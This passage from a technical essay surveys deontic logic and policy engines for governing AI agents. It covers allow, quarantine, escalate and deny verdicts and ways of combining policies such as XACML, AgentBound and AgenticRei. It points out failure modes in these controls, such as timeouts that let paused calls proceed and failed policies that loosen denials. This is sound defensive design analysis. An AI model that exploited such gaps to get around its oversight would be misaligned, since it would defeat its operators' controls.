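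| Facts | O¬publish | P publish | O publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| graphic | proved | not provable | not provable |
| graphic, news | not provable | proved | not provable |
| graphic, news, celebratory | proved | not provable | not provable |

If the policy also lets the platform decline any graphic image ("graphic ⇒P ¬publish"), the theory proves both "P publish" and "P¬publish" for the sober news photograph. In plain defeasible logic, the same two rules would conflict, and r2's conclusion would follow only if r2 ranked above the new rule.

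Chisholm's sentences form a consistent theory in this notation, and no rule follows from the rest. The rules are "⇒O go", which has no conditions, "go ⇒O tell" and "¬go ⇒O ¬tell", and the fact is "¬go". The second rule does not apply, so the theory proves that Jones ought to go and ought not to tell. Part of the pragmatic oddity remains, because the theory proves both duties although Jones can no longer sensibly act on both.

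Factual detachment has a well-known problem. James Forrester's example is that if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. Once "Doe kills" counts as a fact, it follows that Doe ought to kill her gently, even if he could still choose not to kill her at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a restricted form of factual detachment that allows the conclusion only if the condition is already settled. A decision engine can do much the same by recording a violation as a fact only once nobody can prevent it.

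### Weak and strong permission

Governatori and colleagues illustrate weak permission with two rules about a park:

> p1: park, vehicle ⇒O ¬enter
>
> p2: park, emergency ⇒O enter

Both rules apply to an ambulance on an emergency call, and nobody has ranked them. The theory therefore proves neither that the ambulance must stay out nor that it must go in. Entering and staying out are both weakly permitted, because the theory does not prove that either is prohibited. Neither is strongly permitted, because no rule states a permission.

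Weak permission to enter gives the ambulance driver little assurance. It holds here only because two duties conflict and neither prevails, and the tag −∂O ¬enter would be the same if no norm applied at all. Weak permission therefore does not distinguish a conflict between norms from a gap in them, whereas a strong permission can be traced to a particular rule.

The ranking in the image policy matters for the same reason. Without r2 > r1, publishing the sober news photograph is only weakly permitted, even though r2 expressly allows it.

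The two kinds of permission also affect other rules differently. A rule with the condition "P publish" applies only if the theory proves the permission. So the rule "If publishing is permitted, a warning screen is obligatory" covers the news photograph but not a cat photograph that no rule mentions. To cover both, a rule writer can change the condition to "publishing is not forbidden", which requires only −∂O ¬publish.

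An obligation implies a weak permission but not a strong one. If an agent must send a customer a receipt, it follows from the theory that sending it isn't forbidden, but "P send" does not follow. An engine that acts only on strong permissions would therefore block the receipt unless the policy also contained a permissive rule for sending it.

Some theorists doubt that weak and strong permission need to be distinguished. The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin argued that a norm permits in only one sense, and that "weak" and "strong" merely describe how a permission arises within a system of norms. Others have held that explicit permissions add only indifference, but Governatori and colleagues point out that some permissions make sense only as exceptions to an existing prohibition.

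Explicit permissions can also limit later prohibitions. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) includes what logicians call dynamic permission, under which an act is permitted if prohibiting it would prevent someone from exercising an explicit permission. In the paper's example, an explicit permission to express oneself freely yields a permission to print controversial cartoons.

In defeasible deontic logic this protection is only partial. Suppose the platform adds "war imagery ⇒O ¬publish" without ranking it against r2. For a graphic war photograph in a news report, r2 prevents the new prohibition from being proved, but the new rule also blocks r2, so only a weak permission to publish remains.

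### Why a defeater counts as a permission

Governatori and colleagues consider a ban on U-turns at traffic lights, with an exception where a sign allows them. Suppose the exception is written as an obligation rule. If it outranks the ban, every driver who reaches the sign must make a U-turn. If neither rule outranks the other, the U-turn is only weakly permitted.

A defeater avoids both results:

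> Weekend, air pollution ⇒O ¬use car
>
> Weekend, emergency ⇝ use car

In an emergency, a defeater blocks the prohibition on driving without making driving obligatory. Because a permissive exception does the same, Governatori and colleagues let a defeater prove a strong permission.

Governatori and colleagues then ask whether a defeater for "use car" should also block a permission not to use the car. If it did, it would behave almost like an obligation, because a permission to do something does not conflict with a permission not to do it. A defeater therefore opposes only obligations. Defeaters then differ from permissive rules only in that they cannot contain ordered lists of permissions. For example, United States copyright law lets a copyright owner recover actual damages or elect statutory damages instead. Governatori and colleagues model this choice as an ordered list, with actual damages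 as the default.

Moving a policy from plain to deontic defeasible logic can change its results. In plain defeasible logic, the defeater "context unclear ⇝ ¬publish" stops rule r2 from proving "publish". In the deontic version, the same defeater is a permission not to publish, which does not block the permission to publish, "P publish", so a news photograph with an unclear context may be published. For doubt to block that permission, the policy needs an obligation rule, "context unclear ⇒O ¬publish". If neither this rule nor r2 is ranked above the other, the theory proves neither the permission nor the prohibition, so r2 is blocked as it was in the plain version.

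### Duties that arise from a violation

Contrary-to-duty obligations are common in contracts and regulations, often in several steps. Governatori and colleagues write them as a chain with the symbol ⊗, which can be read as "failing that". Suppose a platform has 24 hours to remove a post after a valid notice, must restrict its reach if it misses the deadline, and must report the delay if it does not do that either:

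> c: notice ⇒O remove within 24 hours ⊗ restrict reach ⊗ report delay

The first duty holds as soon as the rule applies. Each later duty requires that the theory prove every earlier duty in the chain and that the platform has fulfilled none of them. Once the deadlines have passed, the possible cases are:

| What the platform did | Duties the theory proves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| removed the post in time | remove | full compliance |
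| missed the deadline, restricted reach | remove, restrict | compliance to a lower degree |
| did neither, reported the delay | remove, restrict, report | compliance to a still lower degree |
| none of the three | remove, restrict, report | violation |

Exceptions can apply to duties within the chain. If a court suspends the removal, the rule "court stay ⇒P ¬remove within 24 hours" blocks the first duty, unless rule c outranks that rule. The later duties then no longer apply either, because the platform has not violated anything.

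The definition ignores time and treats a duty as violated whenever its fulfilment is missing from the facts. Three hours after the notice, rule c therefore already yields the duties to restrict reach and report a delay. The engine has to track the deadlines itself and ignore later steps until they are due.

A chain also differs from separate rules in what counts as compliance. In one example, a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, failing that pay 5 per cent interest, and failing that pay 10 per cent. If these are three separate rules, a customer who pays the 10 per cent interest has broken two of them. If they form one chain, that customer has complied with the contract, though not in the best way.

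Treating compensation for a breach as a lower degree of compliance is reasonable for late payment but less so for other duties. Governatori and colleagues use a chain to represent Australia's consumer credit law, which forbids credit activity without a licence and sets a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. Under that chain, an unlicensed lender who pays the penalty has complied to a lower degree. A regulator who wants the breach to stay on the record should use separate rules for the prohibition and the penalty.

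Governatori and colleagues proved that the logic keeps its linear running time with permissions and chains added.

### Preferences instead of rules

Another family of logics starts from a ranking of possible situations rather than a ranking of rules. In 1969, Bengt Hansson defined q as obligatory given p if q holds in all the best situations where p holds. Chisholm's sentences are consistent under this definition, because Jones goes and tells in the best situations, and does not tell in the best situations where he stays at home. Hansson's logic does not allow factual detachment, so if Jones stays at home, that does not by itself cancel his unconditional duty to tell.

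Exceptions are harder for this approach, because it can treat them like violations. Suppose you should not eat with your fingers, except when eating asparagus, when you should. In the best situations overall, nobody uses their fingers, but in the best situations with asparagus, everybody does. So none of the best situations overall includes asparagus, and it follows in this logic that you ought not to eat it.

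*From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators* (Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues, 2025) avoids this result by deriving the ranking from a finite list of explicit permissions. One situation is at least as good as another if it satisfies every listed permission that the other satisfies. An act is implicitly permitted under a condition if it occurs in at least one of the best situations meeting that condition. It is defeasibly prohibited if a permission not to do it follows from the list but a permission to do it does not. An act that is not defeasibly prohibited is tacitly permitted, which is close to weak permission.

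In the asparagus example, the list contains "not using fingers" and "if asparagus, then fingers". Using your fingers is generally prohibited, but it is obligatory when you eat asparagus. Eating asparagus is not prohibited, because no permission to avoid it follows from the list.

The definition has the awkward consequence that if the list includes p but not ¬p, then ¬p is prohibited and p is obligatory. Adding ¬p to the list cancels the obligation. In defeasible deontic logic, by contrast, r2 never makes publishing obligatory.

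Ciabattoni and colleagues test their logic on a robot at a junction. The robot may cross on green, and may cross on green or flashing orange if no vehicle is coming from the right. The logic gives no permission to cross on red or on orange alone. It does permit crossing when the light is not red and nothing is coming from the right, because a light that is not red must be green or orange. In the rule logic of Governatori and colleagues, the robot would have to identify the colour before a rule for that colour could apply. But in Ciabattoni and colleagues' logic, the list of permissions also makes crossing on green obligatory, unless the designer adds a permission to wait.

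*Deontic Defeasible Description Logic* (Casini, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses preferences to combine norms with expectations. Description logics represent classes of things and their relations. In the paper's example, PhD students usually do not work, people who do not work ought not to pay tax, and workers ought to pay it. The logic first selects the most typical PhD students, then the best situations among those. The result is that PhD students presumably ought not to pay tax, but working PhD students ought to. A moderation policy could similarly combine "pictures from news agencies are usually news reporting" with r2. The 2012 rule logic cannot do this on its own, because "news" must already be a fact.

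Casini and colleagues define permission as the absence of an obligation to the contrary, so their logic has no separate concept of strong permission. The asparagus problem recurs when they state the tax norms for PhD students directly. If PhD students ought not to pay tax and working PhD students ought to, then no working student can be among the best PhD students. The logic therefore implies that PhD students ought not to work.

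Rules are better than Hansson's definition at applying a general norm to a special case. Rule r1 forbids a graphic image whatever else is true of it, unless an opposing rule applies. Under Hansson's definition, a duty that holds for graphic images need not hold for graphic images posted on a Tuesday. Casini and colleagues fix this by assuming that every case is as unexceptional as the norms allow. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) also deals with the problem, but leaves to future work a priority ranking among obligations and permissions that act as exceptions, both of which the image policy depends on.

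Rules also take much less computation. Checking what follows from a policy is PSPACE-complete in the logic of Ciabattoni and colleagues and EXPTIME-complete in that of Casini and colleagues, so in the worst case the time can grow exponentially with the size of the policy. This is a serious drawback for an engine that has to decide on every upload, but it matters less to an author who checks a short policy for unintended permissions before deploying it.

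## What allow, quarantine, escalate and deny mean

Defeasible deontic logic ends with tags such as +∂O ¬publish, and an enforcement point can't act on a tag. It needs to know whether the post or action takes effect now, who decides next, what ends the current state and what duties follow. The four verdicts differ in their answers:

| Verdict | Takes effect now? | Who decides next? | What ends the state? | What duties follow? |
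|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Allow** | yes | nobody | nothing, because the case is settled | any duties attached to the permission, such as showing a warning screen |
| **Quarantine** | no | the decision engine, when it evaluates the case again | a stated condition or a deadline | watching for the condition and acting at the deadline |
| **Escalate** | depends on the policy | a named person or body | a decision by that person or body | passing on the facts and the open question |
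| **Deny** | no | nobody, unless someone appeals | a successful appeal | telling the people affected, usually with a reason |

Some systems return obligations together with the decision. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) defines the evaluation of a request q against a set of policies Π as a pair (d, Γ), where d is the decision and Γ is a set of obligations. Its examples of obligations include notifying someone, writing an audit record and obtaining human approval. Unlike a notification, approval has to come before the action. An engine that returns "allow, with approval" has therefore in effect returned escalate, and an enforcement point that runs the action before handling the obligations would run it without approval. It is safer to attach to allow only obligations that someone can fulfil during or after the action.

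E-mail shows that a denial also works differently without its duties. The IETF's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* is an internet standard that lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank, state how receivers should treat mail that claims to come from that domain but fails verification. It describes two ways to refuse a message. In a full rejection, the receiving server returns an error code, possibly with the reason, and the sending server can notify the sender. In a silent discard, the receiving server reports success and deletes the message. The message is lost either way, but after a silent discard the sender doesn't know there is anything to appeal.

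### Waiting for a condition or for a person

Suppose a shop's AI agent proposes a refund of 450 dollars. If the customer bought the item in a final sale, the engine denies the refund. If the returned parcel is still in transit, the engine quarantines the refund until the warehouse scans the parcel or 14 days have passed. A manager's approval would not help here, because the shop would still be waiting for the parcel. If the agent may refund at most 300 dollars, the engine escalates the case to a manager, because waiting would not bring the refund under the limit.

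Escalate determines who decides a case, and quarantine determines what happens to the item until then, so a case can need both. If a refund is over the limit and the parcel is still in transit, the engine should quarantine and escalate it. The manager can consider the refund before the parcel arrives, but the shop pays only once it has both the approval and the parcel. An engine can also escalate without quarantining, for example when a platform leaves a reported post up while a moderator reviews it.

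*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) specifies both quarantine, which it calls HOLD, and escalation. A HOLD must record the unresolved condition, the event that triggers a new evaluation, a deadline and what happens when the deadline passes. The case can then be denied, pass to someone else or stay unresolved, but the action never runs by default. An ESCALATE verdict must name someone with the authority to make the missing decision, and the action stays blocked in the meantime.

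In this specification, neither state turns directly into an allow. When the parcel arrives, the engine checks every condition again, so if the shop has since revoked the agent's authority to issue refunds, the verdict is a denial. A manager's approval changes what the agent has authority to do, and the engine then makes a new decision, leaving the old verdict unchanged. It must decide again because the reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Even ALLOW only lets the action go on to reserve the money or stock it needs, and if another action has just used up the budget, the verdict becomes HOLD. Wang and colleagues offer a specification with worked examples and have not measured how well a running system follows it.

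A quarantine without a deadline can become a denial that nobody can appeal. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that an engine that can only allow or pause indefinitely is observationally equivalent to one that can only allow or deny. This is true at the payment tool, which receives no call whether a refund is paused or denied. But the customer can appeal only if the refund is denied.

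The action taken at a deadline matters as much as having a deadline. In Tallam's definition of a pause, execution resumes when a condition becomes true or an optional timeout runs out. Taken literally, if the engine pauses a risky call to recheck the agent's authority and the recheck hangs, the call goes ahead once the timeout runs out. Tallam's "defer" avoids this problem because the engine evaluates the case again at the deadline.

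### Why the verdicts are not degrees of severity

The four verdicts don't form a single scale of severity, because allow and deny settle a case, while quarantine postpones the decision and escalate reassigns it. Neither quarantine nor escalate is always more severe than the other. If a customer requests a 450-dollar refund, a manager who approves it in five minutes delays the customer less than a two-week quarantine would, but a month-long review delays the customer more. The final outcome isn't a compromise either, since the customer gets either 450 dollars or nothing. A partial refund would be a true intermediate measure, as are some platform sanctions, such as reducing a post's reach.

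Engineers can object that they have to order the verdicts anyway, because several checks on one action may produce different verdicts and the enforcement point needs a single instruction. A fixed order is the simplest way to get one. Wang and colleagues use DENY ≻ ESCALATE ≻ HOLD ≻ ALLOW. The e-mail standard also orders its three policies, from "none" through "quarantine" to "reject". A domain owner can publish a policy in test mode, which asks receivers to apply the policy one level below it, so "reject" becomes "quarantine" and "quarantine" becomes "none".

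Verdicts can be ordered by which to act on first, without ranking them by severity. The order in Wang and colleagues' specification makes sense when read this way. A definite failure comes first because neither waiting nor approval can fix it, and a missing approval comes before a missing fact because waiting will not produce the approval. The three e-mail policies do form a scale, but only because they all reflect how suspicious the domain owner finds the failing mail and none passes the decision to someone else.

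Reducing several verdicts to one also loses information. If the refund is over the limit and the parcel is in transit, the result is ESCALATE, which doesn't show that the parcel hasn't arrived. This does no harm under Wang and colleagues' rules, because the engine checks again after the manager approves and returns HOLD if the parcel still hasn't arrived. A system that paid as soon as the manager approved would ignore the parcel condition. Engineers therefore need to rank the verdicts or merge them some other way, but the engine should also store the result of each check.

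### From deontic conclusions to verdicts

When the theory proves something about publishing, the verdict is usually straightforward:

| What the theory proves | Verdict |
|---|---|
| O ¬publish | deny |
| P publish | allow |
| O publish | allow, and record a violation if the post does not appear |
| P publish and P ¬publish | allow or deny, as the platform chooses |
| none of these | the logic does not determine a verdict |

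Obligations need their own row because "O publish" does not imply "P publish".

No conclusion in the table leads to quarantine or escalate. If a rule forbids refunds over 300 dollars unless a manager has approved them, such a refund is prohibited until a manager approves it, which would normally mean deny. The engine can return escalate instead only if it has a record that a manager can still grant the approval. If the exception depends on a parcel in transit, the engine needs a record that the parcel may still arrive. The policy therefore has to state which conditions can change and who or what can change them.

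The hard case is the last row, where publishing a sober news photograph is only weakly permitted if nobody has ranked r1 against r2. A permissive system publishes the photograph because it allows whatever is not provably forbidden. A default-deny system refuses whatever is not explicitly permitted, so it blocks the photograph. A third kind of system escalates every case in which the theory proves nothing. All three apply the same logic to the same facts, and their verdicts differ only because of a convention that is not part of the logic.

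### Gaps, conflicts and missing facts

None of the three conventions is right in every case, because failure to prove anything can have different causes. In each of the following cases, the theory proves neither a prohibition nor a permission nor an obligation:

| Image | Cause | What would settle the case | Suitable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A graphic news photograph, with r1 and r2 unranked | conflict | a decision about which rule prevails | escalate to someone with authority to rank the rules |
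| A cat photograph that no rule mentions | gap | a new rule, if the policy needs one | allow, on a platform where people may post whatever no rule forbids |
| A photograph that the image classifier has not examined yet | missing fact | the classifier's result | quarantine until the result arrives |

A permissive system publishes all three images, including the unexamined one, which may be graphic. A default-deny system blocks the cat photograph. A system that always escalates sends every cat photograph to a reviewer. The right verdict in a gap also depends on the setting. Most uploads to a platform break no rule, so it is sensible to allow them. But if no rule covers a payment that an agent proposes, perhaps nobody considered whether the agent should make it, so deny or escalate is the better choice.

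The engine has to examine the rules behind the failed proof to find the cause. If rules on both sides apply and no ranking decides between them, there is a conflict. If a relevant rule fails to apply only because nobody has established one of its conditions, a fact is missing. If neither is true, there is a gap. The test for a missing fact works only if the input distinguishes "not graphic" from "not checked". Defeasible logic gives "graphic" the tag −∂ in both cases, so the engine can't tell them apart unless the classifier also reports "¬graphic" as a fact when it finds nothing. Wang and colleagues distinguish them by giving each check one of three results, PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN.

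A case can involve both a missing fact and a conflict between unranked rules. Suppose r1 and r2 are unranked, r3 still outranks r2, and the photograph's caption has not loaded. If the caption celebrates the violence, r3 overrules r2, the theory proves the prohibition, and nobody needs to rank r1 against r2. The engine should therefore quarantine the photograph briefly before sending the conflict to a reviewer.

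Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-support system applied to Law*, separate the three causes in a system that checks whether law enforcement agencies in the European Union may process or share personal data. For each legal article, the system has one rule for whether the article covers the situation and another for whether the situation meets its conditions. Its response depends on which rules are satisfied:

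- If no article covers the situation, it reports that the situation is outside the scope of the regulations.
- If an article covers the situation but none has its conditions met, it asks the user for more information. It starts with the articles that came closest to being satisfied and asks about the conditions that failed.
- If satisfied rules still contradict one another after all the exceptions have been applied, it shows them to the user and asks which should prevail. The answer becomes a temporary ranking, which the system submits to an expert for validation.

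A weakness of the procedure for contradictions is that it can leave the first decision about the ranking to a user with an interest in the result, such as the officer who wants the data. A true escalation would go directly to the expert.

An engine can also prove a prohibition only because a fact is missing. Article 10 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive allows the processing of sensitive data, such as health records, only where it is strictly necessary, has safeguards and meets one of three further conditions. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues represent this as a default prohibition with Article 10 as its exception. If an officer leaves the question about necessity blank, the default prohibition is the only rule satisfied. Under the paper's algorithm, the result is then "prohibition", and the system never requests the missing answer. The same happens in the image policy when the component that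 recognises news reporting is switched off. Before denying, an engine should therefore check whether an exception failed only because a fact was missing.

The e-mail standard has result codes for some of these causes. "None" means that the domain has published no policy, which is a gap. "Temperror" means that a lookup failed but may succeed later. The receiver may then deliver the message anyway or reject it temporarily so that the sending server can try again. Temporary rejection is a quarantine in which the sender keeps the message. "Permerror" means that another attempt is unlikely to help, so there is little point in waiting. A missing fact therefore justifies quarantine only if the fact can still arrive. The standard has no code for a conflict. If a domain publishes two policy records, the receiver discards both and looks for a policy at the parent domain, so it treats the conflict as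 a gap.

### Other vocabularies

Published systems divide the possible outputs differently. Two of the systems in the table are medical. *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Gárate, Chausa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends a class of antibiotic before laboratory results are available. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks the actions an AI agent proposes in hospital coordination, such as a referral to a nursing facility.

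| Source | Allow | Deny | Quarantine | Escalate | No direct counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouche-Pillon and colleagues | permission, obligation | prohibition | indecisive | contradictory | facultative |
| Wang and colleagues | ALLOW | DENY | HOLD | ESCALATE | |
| Tallam | no interruption | indefinite pause | pause, defer | escalate | narrow, modify, rollback |
| Gárate and colleagues | recommendation | | | | abstention, in five types |
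| Wu and colleagues | APPROVE | VETO | | ESCALATE | REVISE |
| IETF | | reject | quarantine, in name only | | none |

"Facultative" in the legal system means a right not to act. Together with "permission", it leaves the choice to the user, and the paper counts this combination as a seventh output besides the four decided and two undecided ones. On its own, "facultative" shows only that the action is not obligatory. The action may still be prohibited, so an officer who receives this output doesn't know whether the action is allowed.

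The antibiotic system either makes a recommendation or abstains, and it gives each abstention a type. The types are missing inputs, a risk that the rules cannot assess, conflicting signals, an explicit exclusion, and "conservative ambiguity", which covers any remaining uncertainty. After an abstention, the doctor still has to decide how to treat the patient, so an abstention is not a denial. It resembles an escalation to the doctor, except that the system names nobody and sets no deadline. The doctor can tell from the type what to do next, such as ordering a test if an input is missing. "Conservative ambiguity" is the least useful type because it identifies nothing that anyone could fix. Gárate and colleagues evaluate the system on synthetic cases in which abstaining can be the correct answer, so the evaluation doesn't reward guessing. They check whether the system follows its rules but don't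 measure whether patients do better.

REVISE in ClinGuard sends a proposal back to the agent that made it, so that agent, rather than the engine or an authority, acts next. If a plan depends on whether a patient is stable, the software looks for measurable signs, such as blood pressure below a set limit for more than 15 minutes. If it has only free text and its interpretation of that text is uncertain, it returns REVISE or ESCALATE. Hospitals can adjust many of its thresholds, but they cannot change the rule that unresolved uncertainty never leads to approval. This rule excludes the permissive treatment of missing facts. Every type of task must also have a named owner and an escalation route. Wu and colleagues demonstrated the system on past patient records, not in live care.

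Two of Tallam's six interruptions let an agent continue under changed terms. "Narrow" removes some of the agent's permissions, and "modify" rewrites the action, for example by replacing a customer's raw identifier with a coded reference. In terms of the four verdicts, "modify" denies the original action and allows a substitute. The agent receives the substitute as if it had been the original, so the record must contain both. "Rollback" applies after an action has run and tries to reverse its effects. Some actions, such as sending an e-mail, cannot be reversed, so Tallam requires explicit authorisation for them. Interruptions can also follow one another, as when a manager answers an escalation by narrowing the agent's permissions.

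"Quarantine" has its loosest meaning in e-mail. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* announced the May 2026 publication of the current standard, in which "quarantine" means that the domain owner considers mail that fails DMARC's checks suspicious but possibly valid. The standard sets no release condition or deadline. Mail providers commonly deliver such messages to a spam folder, where the recipient can still read them, so by the four questions, e-mail quarantine is closer to an allow with a warning.

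The policies are also only requests, because the receiver makes the final decision. "None" expresses no preference, so it is not an allow, and the receiver may still reject the message on other grounds. The standard forbids receivers to reject mail solely because of a "reject" policy, so that policy is not a denial by itself, and a receiver with no other evidence must treat it as "quarantine". This rule exists because forwarding and mailing lists can make legitimate mail fail the check, and repeated rejections can lead a mailing list to unsubscribe the recipient. The IETF concedes that few receivers make any allowance for such mail and that receivers often reject messages from mailing lists because of a "reject" policy.

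## Combining verdicts from several policies

One request often falls under policies with different authors. Suppose a company's AI agent asks to send a customer dataset to an outside analytics firm. Data protection law permits the transfer because the customers have consented. Company policy forbids all exports of customer data. The agent's team has written rules only about refunds, which don't apply here. The enforcement point must still return a single verdict.

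A superiority relation over all the rules would resolve conflicts between the three policies, but whoever wrote it would have to know every rule in all of them. The alternative is to evaluate each policy separately and then combine the verdicts.

### XACML's combining algorithms

In XACML, the access control language that OASIS publishes, a policy returns one of four results. Permit and Deny correspond to allow and deny. NotApplicable means the policy does not cover the request. Indeterminate means the evaluation failed, for instance because an attribute was missing. *The Logic of XACML* (Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, 2011) formalises the four standard algorithms for combining these results. The table applies them to the export request, where the law returns Permit, the company policy returns Deny and the team's rules return NotApplicable. The last column shows the outcome if the company policy,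 which could only have denied the request, fails with an error instead.

| Algorithm | How it decides | Result for the export | Result if the company policy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| deny-overrides | any Deny wins | Deny | Indeterminate |
| permit-overrides | any Permit wins | Permit | Permit |
| first-applicable | the first policy in the list that applies decides | Permit if the law comes first, Deny if the company policy does | Permit if the law comes first, Indeterminate if the company policy does |
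| only-one-applicable | the single applicable policy decides, and it is an error if there are several | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

Deny-overrides seems right for this request. The law's Permit means only that the law does not prohibit the request, and a company may be stricter than the law. But if a court had ordered the company to hand over the data, the order should override the company's ban. XACML would represent the court order as a Permit too, so an algorithm whose only inputs are the four results cannot treat the two situations differently.

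XACML 3.0 also records what a failed policy could have returned. Indeterminate{D} means the policy could have denied the request but not permitted it, Indeterminate{P} means the reverse, and Indeterminate{DP} means either was possible. Under deny-overrides, a Permit together with an Indeterminate{D} gives Indeterminate{DP}, because the failed policy might have denied the request. A Permit together with an Indeterminate{P} gives Permit, because the failed policy could not have denied it.

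Policies can contain other policies, and each level can have its own combining algorithm. In an example from Ramli and colleagues, a hospital has one policy for patient records and another for medical records. Each policy combines its own rules with deny-overrides, and the hospital combines the two policies with permit-overrides. Doctors may read any patient's record, but a doctor who tries to update the medical record of another doctor's patient gets a Deny. If the patient record policy later gained a rule that lets doctors update any medical record in an emergency, its Permit would override that Deny. Permit-overrides thus allows exceptions, but it also lets any permission in one policy override any prohibition in the other, including prohibitions that nobody meant to weaken.

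OASIS has a successor to XACML 3.0 in draft. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) keeps the general model but lets authors write policies in JSON, YAML or XML, and *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) defines the XML form. The technical committee's three voting members voted unanimously to send the drafts to a 30-day public review, according to OASIS's *Minutes for 17 February 2026 TC Meeting* (2026).

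ACAL drops the only-one-applicable algorithm and keeps the other three. It also has two more that always return either Permit or Deny. Deny-unless-permit returns Deny unless some policy permits the request, and permit-unless-deny returns Permit unless some policy denies it. Permit-unless-deny is risky for the export because if the company policy fails with an error, no policy returns Deny and the data leaves the company.

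### Combining first and resolving conflicts afterwards

Bruns and Huth, in *Access Control via Belnap Logic*, propose a different set of four values, taken from a logic by Nuel Belnap. A policy can grant a request, deny it, leave it undefined or report a conflict. These values are ordered by permissiveness and by information. Deny is the least permissive and grant the most, with the other two between them. Undefined carries the least information and conflict the most, because a conflict contains both a grant and a denial.

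The basic way to combine policies is to pool the information in their results. A grant and an undefined result give a grant, while a grant and a denial give a conflict. The export request receives both a grant and a denial, so the result is a conflict, which a separate step turns into a verdict.

Bruns and Huth show why this step should come last with the example of a city that merges the policies of two libraries. A member of the public asks to enter the coatroom. The first library grants such requests. The second has no coatroom, so its policy leaves the request undefined. Both libraries follow the principle "when in doubt, deny", which turns undefined results and conflicts into denials:

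| When the city applies "when in doubt, deny" | First library | Second library | Combined | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to each policy before combining, and again afterwards | grant | deny | conflict | deny |
| only after combining | grant | undefined | grant | grant |

The first method denies the request only because one library had no reason to write a rule about coatrooms. The company's agent would have the same problem if the team's refund rules ended with "deny everything else". A default-deny convention belongs at the end of the whole process, and the individual policies must be able to return "undefined".

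Keeping conflicts until the end also lets the engine escalate them and apply a default only to gaps. Deny-overrides cannot do this because, when one policy denies a request, it returns Deny whether or not another policy granted it.

Bruns and Huth prove that their language can express every function that combines the four-valued results of several policies into one such result, including a majority vote. For the export, a majority vote returns "undefined" because neither a grant nor a denial has two votes. Voting would be a poor way to combine these policies, since two internal policies could outvote the law.

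The four values cannot represent errors. If the company policy fails to evaluate, the result is neither a gap nor a conflict, because the policy may well cover the request. Ramli and colleagues note that formalisations of XACML based on Belnap's logic sometimes give different results from the standard, and they use six values instead.

### The most restrictive verdict wins

A fixed order of verdicts, like the one Wang and colleagues use for several checks on one action, can also combine policies, with the most restrictive verdict winning. AgentBound, a design for controlling AI agents that Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe, works this way. Three authorities judge each action:

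- The **delegated authorization** sets what the agent can access and how much it can spend.
- The **constitution**, which the agent's owner writes and signs, contains the owner's rules about behaviour, such as when to ask for approval.
- The **site action contract** describes what the action does on the target website or service, including how risky it is and whether anyone can reverse it.

Each authority returns permit, review or deny, where review is a form of escalation. In one example, an agent tries to launch an advertising campaign. Its authorization permits this, but the owner's constitution requires a review, so the combined verdict is review and a person has to approve the launch. Any limits and duties that the authorities attach all apply. An approval satisfies the review but doesn't extend the agent's authorization, so it couldn't have allowed the launch if the authorization had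 denied it.

With this method, adding a policy can never loosen the result, because the combined verdict is the maximum of the individual ones. The order of the policies doesn't matter. A careless or malicious author of a new policy can block actions that should go ahead but cannot release any that another policy blocks. The owner of a prohibition can therefore rely on it without reading anyone else's policies. However, the result may be looser if a policy is removed, for example if the company policy fails to load and the engine carries on without it.

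The drawback is that no policy can make an exception to another policy's prohibition. If a platform's general policy contains r1, which forbids graphic images, and its newsroom puts the exception r2 in a separate policy, every graphic news photograph stays blocked. Exceptions work only within a single policy, so the newsroom has to ask the owner of the general policy to add r2 there. This is a useful check when there are a few teams, but with hundreds, requests pile up and the owner may be tempted to weaken the prohibition for everyone instead of maintaining a long list of exceptions.

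Kaul and colleagues describe a benchmark for AgentBound but have not published results from it. The guarantee about added policies follows from the definition and doesn't depend on such results, but how often the method would block legitimate actions is unknown.

### Named priorities

The other approach lets a policy author state that one rule overrides another, even if the two come from different policies. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype called AgenticRei that does this, and contrasts it with Cedar, a policy language in which a rule that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it.

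AgenticRei intercepts an agent's tool calls and its messages to other agents, and reduces each one to a subject, an action and a resource. The engine then returns PERMIT, PROHIBIT or DEFAULT-DENY. DEFAULT-DENY applies when no rule permits the action or when the engine fails. The language model that runs the agent has no part in the decision. Policies can contain permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which waive obligations. They can also give one named rule priority over another, much like the superiority relation.

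In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the export request, an organisation forbids all exports of regulated datasets. A second rule permits the export if the agent presents a credential from a compliance authority named in the policy, and a priority statement ranks this permission above the prohibition. An agent with no credential, or with one from another issuer, is still refused. Under "most restrictive wins", the permission would have no effect.

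A policy can attach duties to a permission. For instance, an agent may install software on a company server but must then notify the chief information security officer. AgenticRei lets the installation run, adds the duty to the result the agent receives, and registers a deadline. If the agent misses the deadline, the system raises an alert. XACML can also attach obligations to a decision, but it addresses them to the enforcement point and doesn't track whether anyone fulfils them. Addressing them to the agent is more flexible but less reliable, since an agent running on a language model may fail to follow an instruction that ordinary code would carry out.

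The longest example combines all of these elements in a policy for an agent that makes payments:

- The agent must not make a high-value payment on its own.
- It may make the payment if it has a credential from the treasury authority, and this permission outranks the prohibition.
- A payment made under this permission carries a duty to file a report with FinCEN, the US agency that collects reports on financial crime, within 15 days.
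- If the other party belongs to a class of exempt persons, a dispensation waives the report.

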